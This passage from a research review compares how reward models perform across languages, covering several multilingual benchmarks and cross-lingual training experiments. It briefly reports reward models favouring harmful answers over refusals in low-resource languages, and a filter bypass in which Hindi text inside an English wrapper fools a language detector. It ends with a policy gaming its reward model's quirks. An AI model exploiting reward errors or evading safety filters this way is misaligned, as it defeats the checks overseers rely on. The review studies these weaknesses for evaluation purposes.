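| OffsetBias-8B | 89.4 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 80.4 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
| Self-Taught-Llama-70B | 90.0 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 74.1 |

ArmoRM is a percentage point more accurate than OffsetBias in English but 3.5 points less accurate in Chinese. Hong and colleagues describe these results as strong transfer, and all but one of the scores outside English are above 70%. The results look less impressive as error rates, since ArmoRM's more than triples from 9.6% in English to 30.4% in Chinese.

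Script is another possible cause, because it affects tokenization. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, most of which usually covers the scripts that were common in its training data. It may have a single token for a frequent English word but split a Hindi word into many fragments, which the network must then combine to represent the word's meaning. The M-RewardBench results are compatible with this, since none of the four lowest-scoring languages uses Latin or Cyrillic script. But Turkish scores lower than every other Latin-script language in the benchmark. Languages in less common scripts also tend to have less training text, so comparing scripts can't separate the effect of tokenization from the effect of the amount of training text. A cleaner experiment would train base models on the same text with different tokenizers.

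Translation errors in the test can also lower a reward model's accuracy. Gureja and colleagues repeated the evaluation with translations from NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model, and found that Google's better translations raised scores by 1–3%. After filtering and corrections, native speakers agreed with the benchmark's labels on 94.2% of sampled items in Hindi, 95.3% in Indonesian and 98.0% in Spanish. GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.4% in Hebrew, which also suggests that most of the translated pairs still have a recognizable better answer. Translation errors therefore seem too small to explain gaps of 15 points within one model, at least in these languages.

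The way a benchmark is translated may affect scores a good deal. GPT-4o scores 72.1% in Chinese on Hong and colleagues' translation of RewardBench and 79.8% on M-RewardBench, a gap of 7.7 points, compared with only 1.5 points in Spanish. The two evaluations may also differ in their items, prompts and version of GPT-4o, but those differences would probably affect Spanish as well. Some of ArmoRM's apparent loss in Chinese could therefore come from the test, and accuracies from the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

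### Low-resource languages

M-RewardBench provides little evidence about languages with scarce data. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, notes that none of M-RewardBench's 23 languages counts as low-resource, and adds Kazakh to its own benchmark for that reason.

Accuracy is much lower in *Relic* than on M-RewardBench. *Relic* covers the Indian languages Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. It uses translated and manually checked versions of three English preference datasets: PKU-SafeRLHF (safety), HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) and WebGPT (answers to factual questions). Each cell below gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, followed by that of a 3-billion-parameter classifier.

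| Language | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3 / 53.2 | 50.3 / 51.2 | 51.7 / 54.6 |
| Santali | 43.8 / 51.9 | 61.0 / 56.4 | 45.9 / 53.3 |
| Manipuri | 47.9 / 53.7 | 59.3 / 51.1 | 48.9 / 46.5 |
| Odia | 62.5 / 52.3 | 50.1 / 56.2 | 53.2 / 54.8 |

The 24 accuracies average 52.7%, and five are below 50%. The main results don't show how much accuracy was lost, because they don't include English accuracy on the same pairs, and human preferences in such datasets can be hard to predict even in English. The score distributions are clearer evidence of a loss. On safety questions, the 8B model's scores for safe and unsafe answers were well separated in English and Hindi but overlapped heavily in Bodo. On a question about how to hotwire a car, the unsafe answer in Bodo scored higher (−2.45) than the safe one (−3.64).

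*Relic* also proposes a remedy that leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. A separate retrieval model chooses labelled examples from related languages with more data, such as Hindi and Bengali, and these are placed before the prompt. While the retrieval model trains, the reward model scores a labelled answer in the target language many times, each time with a different pair of good and bad examples before it. The retrieval model learns to choose the pair that most raises the score of a good answer or lowers the score of a bad one.

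With eight examples, the average of the 24 accuracies rose to 65.0%. The best result was 77.7%, for Odia on PKU-SafeRLHF. The base model must therefore have some usable knowledge of these languages that the reward model doesn't use without examples. The method isn't zero-shot, because training the retrieval model requires answers in the target language labeled good or bad.

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) covered a wider set of languages in *MM-EVAL*, a benchmark with 18 languages in its main part. They tested five reward models and seven language models acting as judges. They counted a language as low-resource if it made up 0.1% or less of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Average accuracy in low-resource languages was 18.4% lower than in English on safety and 12.8% lower on questions about the language itself, such as which words rhyme.

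On safety, the 12 evaluators' average accuracy across all languages was about 42%. Random errors would pull accuracy towards 50%, so an average below that means many evaluators consistently preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. The lower scores in low-resource languages could reflect a stronger preference for compliance as well as poorer comprehension of the text.

On mathematical reasoning, accuracy was higher in low-resource languages than in English. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the right and wrong solutions in each language, and Son and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to its wrong solutions being less convincing in languages it knew poorly. This made the evaluators' task easier, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that they judged better. Parallel benchmarks such as M-RewardBench avoid this problem, but in practice a reward model scores answers that a policy wrote in the target language,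 and a policy that is weak in that language may make mistakes that are easier to detect.

A further part of MM-Eval covers 122 languages with parallel content. The preferred answer is a reading-comprehension exercise, and the rejected one combines a passage, question and options from different exercises. Son and colleagues measured the average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers in each language, ΔSᵢ, and summarized the gaps in a Language Consistency Index:

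LCI = (1/N) Σ (ΔSᵢ / ΔS_max)

Here N is the number of languages and ΔS_max is the largest gap in any of them. An index of 1 means the gap is the same in every language, and 0.6 means the average gap is 60% of the largest. Proprietary judges scored near or above 0.8, while open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6. Because the index depends on the largest gap, one unusually easy language can lower it.

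For the three evaluators whose scores Son and colleagues plotted, including the same 8B Skywork model as in *Relic*, the gap between good and bad answers shrank as resources fell, because good answers scored lower and bad answers scored higher. A smaller gap lowers accuracy just as a larger error does. In the earlier illustration, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, narrowing the gap from 1 point to 0.5 would lower expected accuracy from about 92% to 76%.

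The written explanations from one judge, Prometheus2-8x7B, help show what went wrong. It gave a good exercise 5 points in English but gave the Malayalam version 1 point, saying the question seemed unrelated to the passage. It gave an incoherent exercise 1 point in English but 5 in Amharic, where it praised a connection that didn't exist. Classifier reward models don't write explanations, so it isn't clear whether their scores converge for the same reason.

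### Results from 2026

Newer reward models score much higher on M-RewardBench. *CroCo* reports an average of 88.2% over the 23 languages for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has a multilingual base model and was trained on English-only preference data. That is 12 points above URM, the best classifier in the original study, and almost 5 points above GPT-4 Turbo. A current general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reaches 90.8% as a judge.

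The paper lists individual scores for six languages: 90.2% in German and French, 90.6% in Portuguese, 90.9% in Spanish, 91.0% in Italian and 91.3% in Dutch. They average 90.7%. For the overall average to be 88.2%, the other 17 languages must average about 87.3%, or 3.4 points less. The older URM was far less accurate overall, but had almost the same gap in 2024 (78.6% and 75.3%). Qwen3.6's gap is only about 0.6 points. The 87.3% average could also include a much lower score in one language, as URM's did for Hebrew.

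*CroCo* gives no English score for the Skywork model, so these figures don't show how much accuracy the model loses outside English. Its training data may also overlap with RewardBench, whose English items have been public since 2024. If the model learned from some of those items, its accuracy on their translations would overstate how well it judges new answers. A comparison on newly written pairs would avoid this problem.

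A higher M-RewardBench score may also not mean that a reward model is more useful. Son and colleagues had five reward models each choose the best of 32 answers to competition mathematics problems in several languages. The models' success had almost no correlation with their M-RewardBench scores but a strong one with their MM-Eval scores (R² = 0.85). This finding is tentative because the test covered only five models and one kind of task.

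Training on more languages is another way to raise accuracy. *mR3*, a family of generative reward models trained on multilingual data, reportedly outperforms GPT-OSS-120B on multilingual benchmarks while being up to nine times smaller. In a study with 20 annotators and 12 languages, people also preferred its written reasoning, including in very low-resource languages absent from its training data. These results suggest that low accuracy in a language can be improved, though they don't measure transfer from English because the training data was multilingual.

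Accuracy can't detect the shifts in score between languages described earlier. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared the absolute scores of four reward models and four prompted judges on M-RewardBench. Languages with less web text tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and its average score was −0.81, and English had the lowest average.

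This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that some classifiers score English answers higher. But they changed only the language of the answer, while Zhou and colleagues also changed the language of the prompt. A reward model could penalize a mismatch between prompt and answer and still give higher scores to whole conversations in Hindi than in English. The result is easier to reconcile with MM-Eval. If the scores of bad answers rise more than those of good answers fall, the average score rises while the gap between good and bad answers narrows.

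The shift matters when a developer uses one cut-off for all languages, as in a safety filter. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off at the median score for each model and category, then compared pass rates across languages. On safety items, the 8B Skywork model ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of answers passed in English and 67% in Ukrainian. In one item, a user asks why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer accepts the premise. The model ranked the two answers correctly in both languages, but the worse one scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

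Zhou and colleagues say that professionals translated M-RewardBench, but Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate, so some of the differences in score could come from translation. Zhou and colleagues also say that accuracy is uniformly high, which is hard to reconcile with the overall averages of 76.2% and 70.5% that Gureja and colleagues report for two of the same reward models. The shift appears in all eight evaluators and in two other judges that Zhou and colleagues tested separately.

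Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models give higher scores when they are less certain. Answers that were less probable under the base model tended to score higher, but language still predicted the score after the researchers controlled for this. A separate threshold for each language would correct the average shift in scores between languages, provided the filter identifies the language correctly. When the researchers put Hindi content inside an English wrapper, a standard language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. The filter then applied the lower English threshold to those prompts, and the share of answers that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

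## English preferences compared with translated preferences

An English-trained reward model loses accuracy in other languages, but the alternatives may be worse. The cheapest alternative is translate-train, which trains the reward model on machine-translated English preference pairs. In October 2024, Hong and colleagues compared the two options using the same preferences for both.

### One set of preferences in five languages

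Hong and colleagues assembled about 108,000 English preference pairs from five sources. They used SafeRLHF, HelpSteer2 and OffsetBias whole, and kept the prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset, that had one harmful and one harmless response. The largest source was a sample of 60,000 synthetic pairs, written by two language models and labelled by ArmoRM, an English-trained reward model. They held back a fifth of the combined data and used X-ALMA, a translation model, to translate the rest, about 86,000 pairs, into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained one reward model on each version.

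The test was RewardBench, in English and translated into the same four languages. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the English-trained model, then that of the model trained on translations into the test language. The average weights chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning equally. The first two base models are from the main experiment, and the third is from the paper's appendix.

| Test language | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
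|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.0 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Spanish | 79.3 / 75.0 | 78.1 / 75.5 | 80.1 / 81.0 |
| Italian | 79.0 / 73.0 | 79.0 / 75.8 | 80.0 / 79.1 |
| Korean | 71.6 / 67.3 | 72.8 / 68.5 | 73.3 / 72.7 |
| Chinese | 70.2 / 65.6 | 72.2 / 69.4 | 70.7 / 69.6 |

With the 3B base models, the English-trained reward model won in all four languages, by 4.3 to 6.0 points with Llama and 2.6 to 4.3 with Qwen. Hong and colleagues report an average advantage of 3–4% in their abstract. The averages in their table are 4.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen.

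These advantages are much smaller than the accuracy lost in moving from English to another language. The English-trained Llama model scores 4.6 points higher in Chinese than its Chinese-trained counterpart, but 19.8 points lower than it does in English. It still gets three in ten Chinese pairs wrong.

A larger base model didn't reduce that loss. Moving from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-7B raised the English-trained model's accuracy by 3.1 points in English and lowered it by 1.5 in Chinese.

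### Is English a lingua franca?

Hong and colleagues call English a lingua franca for reward modelling, meaning that English preference data works best whatever the target language. The results for the two smaller base models support this. With each, the English-trained reward model averaged higher than the other four reward models in every test language, including Korean and Chinese.

The 7B results support it much less. The English-trained model's advantage over the target-language model shrinks to between −0.9 and +1.1 points, and the Spanish-trained model is arguably the best overall. It leads in Spanish (81.0%), Italian (80.7%) and Chinese (73.2%), and trails the English-trained model by 0.3 points in Korean. It averages 77.0% across the four languages, against 76.0% for the English-trained model. In Chinese, the English-trained model comes fourth of five, behind those trained on Spanish,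 Korean and Italian translations.

Differences of about a point mean little here. Two of the four equally weighted categories contain only a few hundred pairs each, and the paper gives a single score per model, with no spread across repeated training runs. In the 7B results, the language of the preference data seems to have made little difference to the average, except perhaps in Chinese. A stronger base model may be better at learning from imperfect translations, which would explain why the gap closed. But this is one model from one family, and Hong and colleagues didn't test a larger Llama.

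Matching the training language to the test language also did not consistently help. The three base models and four target languages give 12 comparisons among the five reward models. The English-trained model was best in nine of them and the Spanish-trained model in three. The model trained on the test language came first only once, with Qwen2.5-7B in Spanish.

### Reasoning and chat pull in opposite directions

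The averages combine very different results. The next table shows how many points higher or lower the English-trained model scored than the target-language model in each category, first with Llama and then with Qwen2.5-3B.

| Test language | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 / +2.0 | +2.0 / −0.2 | +1.3 / +3.5 | +6.9 / +5.4 |
| Italian | +7.6 / +6.1 | +6.8 / +0.4 | +0.2 / +2.7 | +9.4 / +3.2 |
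| Korean | +0.2 / +2.3 | +0.6 / −1.6 | +3.4 / +4.5 | +12.9 / +12.2 |
| Chinese | −14.0 / −11.1 | +4.1 / +3.1 | +1.4 / +2.5 | +26.7 / +16.9 |

Most of the English advantage in Korean, and all of it in Chinese, comes from the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and programming. Without that category, the English-trained models would still lead in Spanish, Italian and Korean, by 1.4 to 4.9 points. In Chinese they would trail by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen.

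Hong and colleagues attribute the reasoning results to English training doing less damage to the base model's representations. Results in the appendix suggest that translation errors may also be a cause. With all three base models, the Chinese-trained reward model was the worst of the five at Chinese reasoning, below even the ones trained on Korean or Italian. The Llama version scored 52.6% on these items, close to chance, but 86.6% on the English originals, so it had evidently learned to tell good solutions from bad ones but couldn't do so in the language it was trained on. If the translation system garbled formulas or code in some Chinese training pairs, the model would have learned from examples in which the "correct" solution was no longer correct.

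The test itself may contain similar damage. ArmoRM fell from 97.3% on English reasoning to between 73.6% and 78.5% on the four translated versions, a loss of about 20 points. The ten best models on M-RewardBench lost only 2.3 points on average in reasoning, so a loss of 20 points looks suspiciously large. A damaged test would lower every model's score and would not necessarily favour the English-trained model, but it would make the absolute losses in reasoning larger than they would be on well-translated problems.

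The opposite failure appears in ordinary Chinese chat, where the English-trained models scored lower than the Chinese-trained ones: 54.7% against 68.7% for Llama, 58.7% against 69.8% for Qwen 3B, and 55.0% against 67.9% for Qwen 7B. The same English-trained models scored about 90% on English chat. The category is small, so each figure could be off by five or six points, but a gap of 11 to 14 points across three base models is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who used the overall average to choose a reward model for a Chinese chatbot would pick the one that does worse on ordinary conversation.

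Reward models can avoid this failure without Chinese preference data. With Qwen2.5-7B, the Spanish-trained model reached 71.5% on Chinese chat and the Korean-trained one 73.5%, both better than the Chinese-trained model. All four non-English training sets are translations, and so is the test. Models trained on translated text may have learned to penalize awkward phrasing less than the English-trained model does. If so, the gap would be smaller on chat written by Chinese speakers. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and there could be others, such as the English-trained model wrongly applying a pattern learned from English answers to Chinese text.

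### What the translation leaves out

The English model learned from original text and the other four learned from machine translations, so if the English model performs best, the reason could be that English is a better language for preference training or that original text is better than translated text. One way to separate these explanations would be to translate the English pairs into Spanish and back, then train a sixth reward model on the result. If that model did no better than the four trained on translations, translation would be the likely cause of the English model's advantage.

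The experiment also contains no preferences originally collected in a language other than English. No Korean speaker compared two Korean answers. Every Korean label was originally a judgment of English text, and ArmoRM labeled more than half of the pairs in the source data. The test labels also come from English, so the test cannot measure whether a reward model has learned what Korean speakers value in a Korean answer.

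ArmoRM's part in the labelling also weakens a secondary claim by Hong and colleagues, who point out that their 3B models are on par with ArmoRM, which its developers trained on more than 550,000 pairs. Their English-trained Llama model scores 90.0% in English, compared with ArmoRM's 90.4%. But it was trained largely on ArmoRM's judgments and so partly learned to imitate it. The result is therefore little evidence of how much preference data a reward model needs without another model's judgments to learn from.

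Translated data is still the right comparison for a developer who has only English preferences, because translating them is the realistic alternative. Which works better may depend on the base model and the task. In Wu and Choudhury's DIAL experiment, translated preferences did better than English ones, averaging 66% against 62%. Two differences should have favored translation. Their base model, Gemma-2b, is smaller and probably weaker outside English, so it had more to gain from training in the target language, and their Reddit questions contained little code or mathematics for translation to damage.

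A developer could also keep the reward model in English and translate each answer into English before scoring it. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* tested this with an implicit reward model. Preference training with these scores made the policy worse in every language except English. When the model scored the untranslated answers, the policy improved in every language, by 3.2% to 5.5%. Translation may hurt an implicit reward model more than a classifier, because the implicit model's score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and translation replaces all of them.

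### Training a policy on the two kinds of score

Hong and colleagues also checked whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies. They translated 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback into each target language, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four answers to each, and scored the answers with either an English-trained or a target-language reward model. For each language, they then trained the same Qwen model with DPO, using the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

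GPT-4o compared each answer to 805 translated prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Training with the English-trained reward model's labels raised the win rate in all four languages, by 9.5% on average and by 11.8 percentage points at most. These figures are consistent if the average is also in percentage points. Because the comparison was with a strong model rather than the policy before training, a win rate below 50% can still represent a large improvement.

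Policies trained on the English-trained reward model's labels matched or beat those trained on labels from the model trained on translated preferences, and were never more than 1.5 points behind. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about three points, so the test doesn't show that either kind of label is better. A developer could have skipped translating 86,000 preference pairs without a measurable loss.

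A difference of several points in accuracy thus had little visible effect on the policy. One reason may be that DPO used only the best and worst of four answers. These differ more in quality than a typical pair, and two reward models that rank similar answers differently can still pick the same best and worst.

The size of the gain depends on how far one trusts GPT-4o as a judge in Korean or Italian. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the known biases of model judges. Such judges tend to rate long answers higher, so a useful control would train another policy with the longest of the four answers as chosen and the shortest as rejected. Any gain that this policy also achieved wouldn't require a reward model.

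### Native preferences

Chinese provides the best available comparison between English preferences and native ones. *Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 2,492 Chinese prompts, each with five answers that human annotators ranked by comparing three at a time. The prompts came partly from public datasets and partly from real users. Wen and colleagues also trained reward models from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on existing English and Chinese preference datasets, and on new Chinese data of their own. The table gives the accuracy of a selection of these models.

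| Preference data | Public prompts | User instructions |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF-cn (Chinese) | 70.4 | 64.6 |
| Huozi (Chinese) | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| HH-RLHF (English) | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| UltraFeedback (English) | 76.8 | 74.8 |
| New Chinese data, judged by GPT-4o | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| New Chinese data, judged by people | 85.2 | 82.3 |

Among the existing datasets, the English ones did better. UltraFeedback beat Huozi, the best Chinese dataset, by 4.0 points on public prompts and 6.6 on user instructions. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' result, on a test whose answers and judgments were originally in Chinese. The closest match to their experiment is the comparison between HH-RLHF and HH-RLHF-cn, whose name suggests a Chinese version of the same data. The English version leads by 4.9 and 9.4 points, respectively. But existing Chinese datasets are often small or limited to one domain, so the other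 comparisons may reflect the datasets' quality more than their language.

Training on the new human judgments beat training on UltraFeedback by 8.4 and 7.5 points, so good native data can do considerably better than English data, even with a large multilingual base model. The row above it in the table helps explain the gap. When GPT-4o judged the Chinese answers, the resulting reward model was about as accurate as the one trained on UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's judgments of English answers. The large gain came only when people judged the Chinese answers.

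Some of that gain comes from the match between training and test. Human annotators labelled the new training data and the test data by the same procedure, and many of the answers in both came from the same language models. UltraFeedback had neither advantage. Isolating the value of native judgments would require English data collected by the same procedure, which Wen and colleagues didn't collect. The reward model trained on the human judgments also scored 89.7% on the English RewardBench, so the preferences aren't purely Chinese in content.

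There is less evidence from larger sets of languages. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties, rated by native speakers from each region for fluency, tone and local fit. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B as a generative judge. Training on every variety raised its accuracy at predicting a win, loss or tie from 57.1% to 60.0%. Training on only the English pairs made it worse than the baseline when tested on all the languages.

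This is a failure of transfer from English, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. The 47 varieties each have about 100 of the 4,675 training pairs. Even with several varieties of English, the English-only judge learned from a few hundred pairs, while the multilingual judge learned from thousands. A fairer test would give both judges the same number of pairs. Many of the prompts are also about local customs and expressions, for which English preferences are least likely to be informative.

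HelpSteer3-Preference contains human judgments in English and 13 other languages. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English samples and another on the multilingual ones, both from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and measured their accuracy on two English tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The multilingual model scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%), and the English model scored higher on JudgeBench (73.7% against 69.4%). These results show that native preferences from other languages transfer well to English, but they don't measure transfer from English to other languages. Wang and colleagues also used each reward model to train a policy. The policy's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. The two policies also trained on different prompts, which may account for part of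 the difference.

The RM-Bench results also show how easily an effect of the data source can be mistaken for an effect of language. When the better answer was short and the worse one long, the English model chose correctly 59.8% of the time and the multilingual model 78.3%. When both answers were short, both models were about 85% accurate. Different companies supplied the annotators for the English and multilingual parts of the data, and most of the English prompts came from a different collection of user conversations than the multilingual ones. These differences could explain the English model's bias toward long answers, which nothing about English explains. Testing the same two reward models on native pairs in the 13 languages would be more informative, but it would also need to control for these differences.

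## Selecting answers and reinforcement learning with a reward model from another language

In April 2024, Wu and colleagues tested every pairing of a reward model and a policy from six languages. Their models were small and are now old, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current systems. The comparisons between native and foreign reward models are more useful, because people rated the training data in each language and none of the preferences were translated.

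### How the experiments worked

The summarization data came from Seahorse, a collection of documents and summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Wu and colleagues used only the human ratings of overall quality, good or bad, so each summarization reward model was a binary classifier of single summaries. For dialog, they used preference pairs from OpenAssistant in its three largest languages, English, Spanish and Russian. The base model was mT5-XL (3.7 billion parameters) for summarization and PaLM-2-XXS for dialog.

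In each language, the researchers fine-tuned a policy on example answers and then trained a reward model starting from that policy. They paired every reward model with every policy, for 36 combinations in summarization and nine in dialog. They tested each combination with best-of-n selection, using 64 answers per prompt, and separately with PPO. The PPO runs were short. For summarization, the policy trained for 1,000 steps, after 2,000 steps that trained only the value model, which estimates the expected reward.

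The judges were PaLM-2-L, GPT-4 and, for some combinations, people. A target-language reward model also scored the results. All win rates are against the fine-tuned policy in the same language.

### The English reward model in best-of-64 selection

The table gives PaLM-2-L's win rates for summaries. Each row is a reward model and each column is the language of the policy.

| Reward model | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
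|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| English | 56.4 | 55.5 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 58.0 |

The English reward model beat the native reward model in all five other languages, by 3.7 points in Spanish and 7.1 in Russian. It also came out ahead in all five when GPT-4 was the judge, though by only 0.4 points in Turkish. In dialog, PaLM-2-L preferred the English model's choices more often than the native model's in Spanish (65.0% against 62.4%) and Russian (59.6% against 52.5%).

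The policy's language affected the win rate even more than the reward model's. Every reward model achieved at least 63% in Russian, while none exceeded 57% in German or English. This may be because the Russian policy's 64 answers differed widely in quality, which can make selection more effective.

English also had the most training data for its summarization reward model, 14,031 examples against 7,679 to 8,741 for the other languages. Wu and colleagues point out that data quantity doesn't match the full ranking of source languages. Spanish, for example, had more data than German or Turkish but a slightly lower average win rate. But the non-English datasets differ little in size, so comparing them is a weak test of whether English did better because it had 60% more data. Training an English reward model on about 8,000 examples would test this directly.

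Another of their experiments suggests that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. A reward model trained on about 22,400 English and German examples combined had win rates all within one point of the English model's. Either more data had stopped helping by then, or it needed to be in English to help. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the English data might have had more or better annotators.

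Neither the amount of pretraining text nor grammatical and phonological similarity between languages predicted which source language would work best. Russian had the second-largest share of mT5's training text but was the weakest source in best-of-64. Of 123 features in a standard database of the world's languages, only four were significant before correction for multiple tests, and chance alone would produce about six. For best-of-n selection, the paper advises choosing a source that has worked for other targets, with English as a reasonable default.

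### What people preferred

People judged only English and Spanish answers. The brackets give approximate 95% intervals, based on 100 comparisons for best-of-64 and 250 for PPO.

| Task and method | Policy | English reward model | Spanish reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-64 | English | 60.9 (51–70) | 62.6 (53–72) |
| Summaries, best-of-64 | Spanish | 67.4 (58–77) | 69.0 (60–78) |
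| Summaries, PPO | English | 61.4 (55–67) | 58.7 (53–65) |
| Summaries, PPO | Spanish | 65.9 (60–72) | 62.7 (57–69) |
| Dialog, best-of-64 | English | 67.6 (58–77) | 71.4 (63–80) |
| Dialog, best-of-64 | Spanish | 52.0 (42–62) | 56.4 (47–66) |

These results confirm that an English reward model can improve Spanish summaries. It is unclear whether it improves them more than a Spanish reward model does, because the differences are small and the English model did better with only one of the two methods. The English model had larger advantages in Russian and Turkish, but the evidence for them comes only from model judges.

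The abstract's headline preference of more than 70% comes from applying a Spanish reward model to English dialog. Applying an English reward model to Spanish dialog gave a win rate of 52.0%, which is compatible with no gain. The win rate for that combination had been 65.0% with PaLM-2-L as the judge and 58.0% with GPT-4.

Answer length may contribute to this disagreement. On the Spanish dialog pairs, the English reward model was 68.4% accurate, and a rule based only on length was 68.1% accurate. Wu and colleagues note that their dialog reward models agreed with the length rule on 72.6% of items, which is more often than the 56.6% expected by chance but far from always. If PaLM-2-L's judgments were also biased toward longer answers, they would have overstated the gain, but the paper doesn't report win rates that control for length.

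### Reinforcement learning changes the ranking

PPO also improved most of the summarization policies, but English was no longer the best source language for the reward model. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, the Vietnamese reward model gave the highest win rate in the other five languages, including 65.2% in Spanish and 63.9% in German. The German reward model was the best for Vietnamese. GPT-4 also ranked the Vietnamese model first in those five languages.

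With PaLM-2-L as the judge, the English reward model still did better than the native one in four of its five target languages, by 0.8 to 3.0 points, but worse in German, at 55.9% against 59.4%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the two models were within a point of each other in every target language.

The Vietnamese reward model's strong result in PPO is hard to explain, since it finished second to last in best-of-64. The paper reports one result per combination, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune the training settings for each pair, so a reward model could rank highly because its scores suited the common settings. In dialog, PPO brought almost no gain with a reward model from any source language, with win rates between 47.5% and 54.5% as judged by PaLM-2-L. OpenAssistant's developers had also found reinforcement learning ineffective on their data.

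English also has a mixed record in more recent work on reinforcement learning. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained policies separately in eleven languages with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and tested each policy in all eleven. English was often not the best training language for transfer, and for two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. Training in the test language generally worked best. However, the paper varied the language used to train the policy and didn't compare preference reward models from different languages.

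### How far each method moves the policy

The KL divergence between the new and the original distribution of answers gives a common scale for best-of-n and PPO. For best-of-n, it has a simple upper bound. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. If no two answers tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a randomly chosen answer. For the best of n it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so high values become much more likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected answers:

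KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n for the best of n. With n = 64, the result is

ln 64 − 63/64 ≈ 4.16 − 0.98 ≈ 3.17 nats

A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. The formula is an upper bound because a real policy can generate the same answer more than once, and choosing among duplicates changes nothing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows in numerical examples that the true divergence can level off as n increases, while the formula keeps rising.

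The bound does not depend on the language or the reward model, so it is 3.17 nats for all 36 summarization combinations, even though their win rates range from 46.5% to 70.7%. Limiting divergence does not guarantee that the selected answers are better.

In PPO, the divergence was below 3.17 nats in 32 of the 36 combinations, and the four exceptions were all Vietnamese policies. The Russian policy hardly changed, diverging by 0.01 to 0.15 nats across all six reward models. Its win rates of 50% to 55% are therefore a poor test of those reward models, most of which had brought large gains in Russian best-of-64.

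### Translating the ratings or the example answers

Wu and colleagues also tried translate-train for every pair of languages, using Google Translate. In best-of-64, its average win rate over the 30 pairs of different languages was 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for the reward models used directly.

About three-quarters of this difference comes from the pairs with English as the source. The English reward model averaged 64.7% in the other five languages, while reward models trained on translated English data averaged 58.7%. For the other five source languages, the averages were 57.6% for direct use and 57.2% for translation. When English was the target, translation was better by 1.6 points on average.

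Translation thus removed the advantage English had as a source. It may have garbled details on which the English ratings depended, or English data may work best with a reward model whose earlier fine-tuning was also in English. In either case, a developer with English ratings had no reason to translate them for these summaries.

Another experiment tested the case where a developer also lacks example answers in the target language. Wu and colleagues translated the English examples, fine-tuned the policy on the translations, and used the English reward model to choose the best of 64 answers. This selection didn't make up for the poor quality of the candidates. The chosen answers were worse than those from a policy fine-tuned on real target-language examples in all five languages, with win rates from 14.4% in German to 47.1% in Turkish.

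Most of the drop in win rates seems to have come from a mismatch in the type of text, since each language's examples came from a different mix of news and how-to articles. When Wu and colleagues translated the target-language examples into English and back, which keeps their content but adds translation errors, win rates recovered to between 45.3% and 61.7%. PPO depended less on the example answers. With translated English examples, its win rates were 51.9% to 59.6% in four languages, but only 28.8% in German.

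### The over-optimization hypothesis

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model from another language sometimes works better because it is harder to exploit. Suppose a Spanish reward model has learned from quirks in its training data to overvalue certain Spanish words. A Spanish policy can raise its score by using those words more often. If an English reward model overvalues certain English words instead, the Spanish policy will rarely write them, so it has less opportunity to exploit the error.

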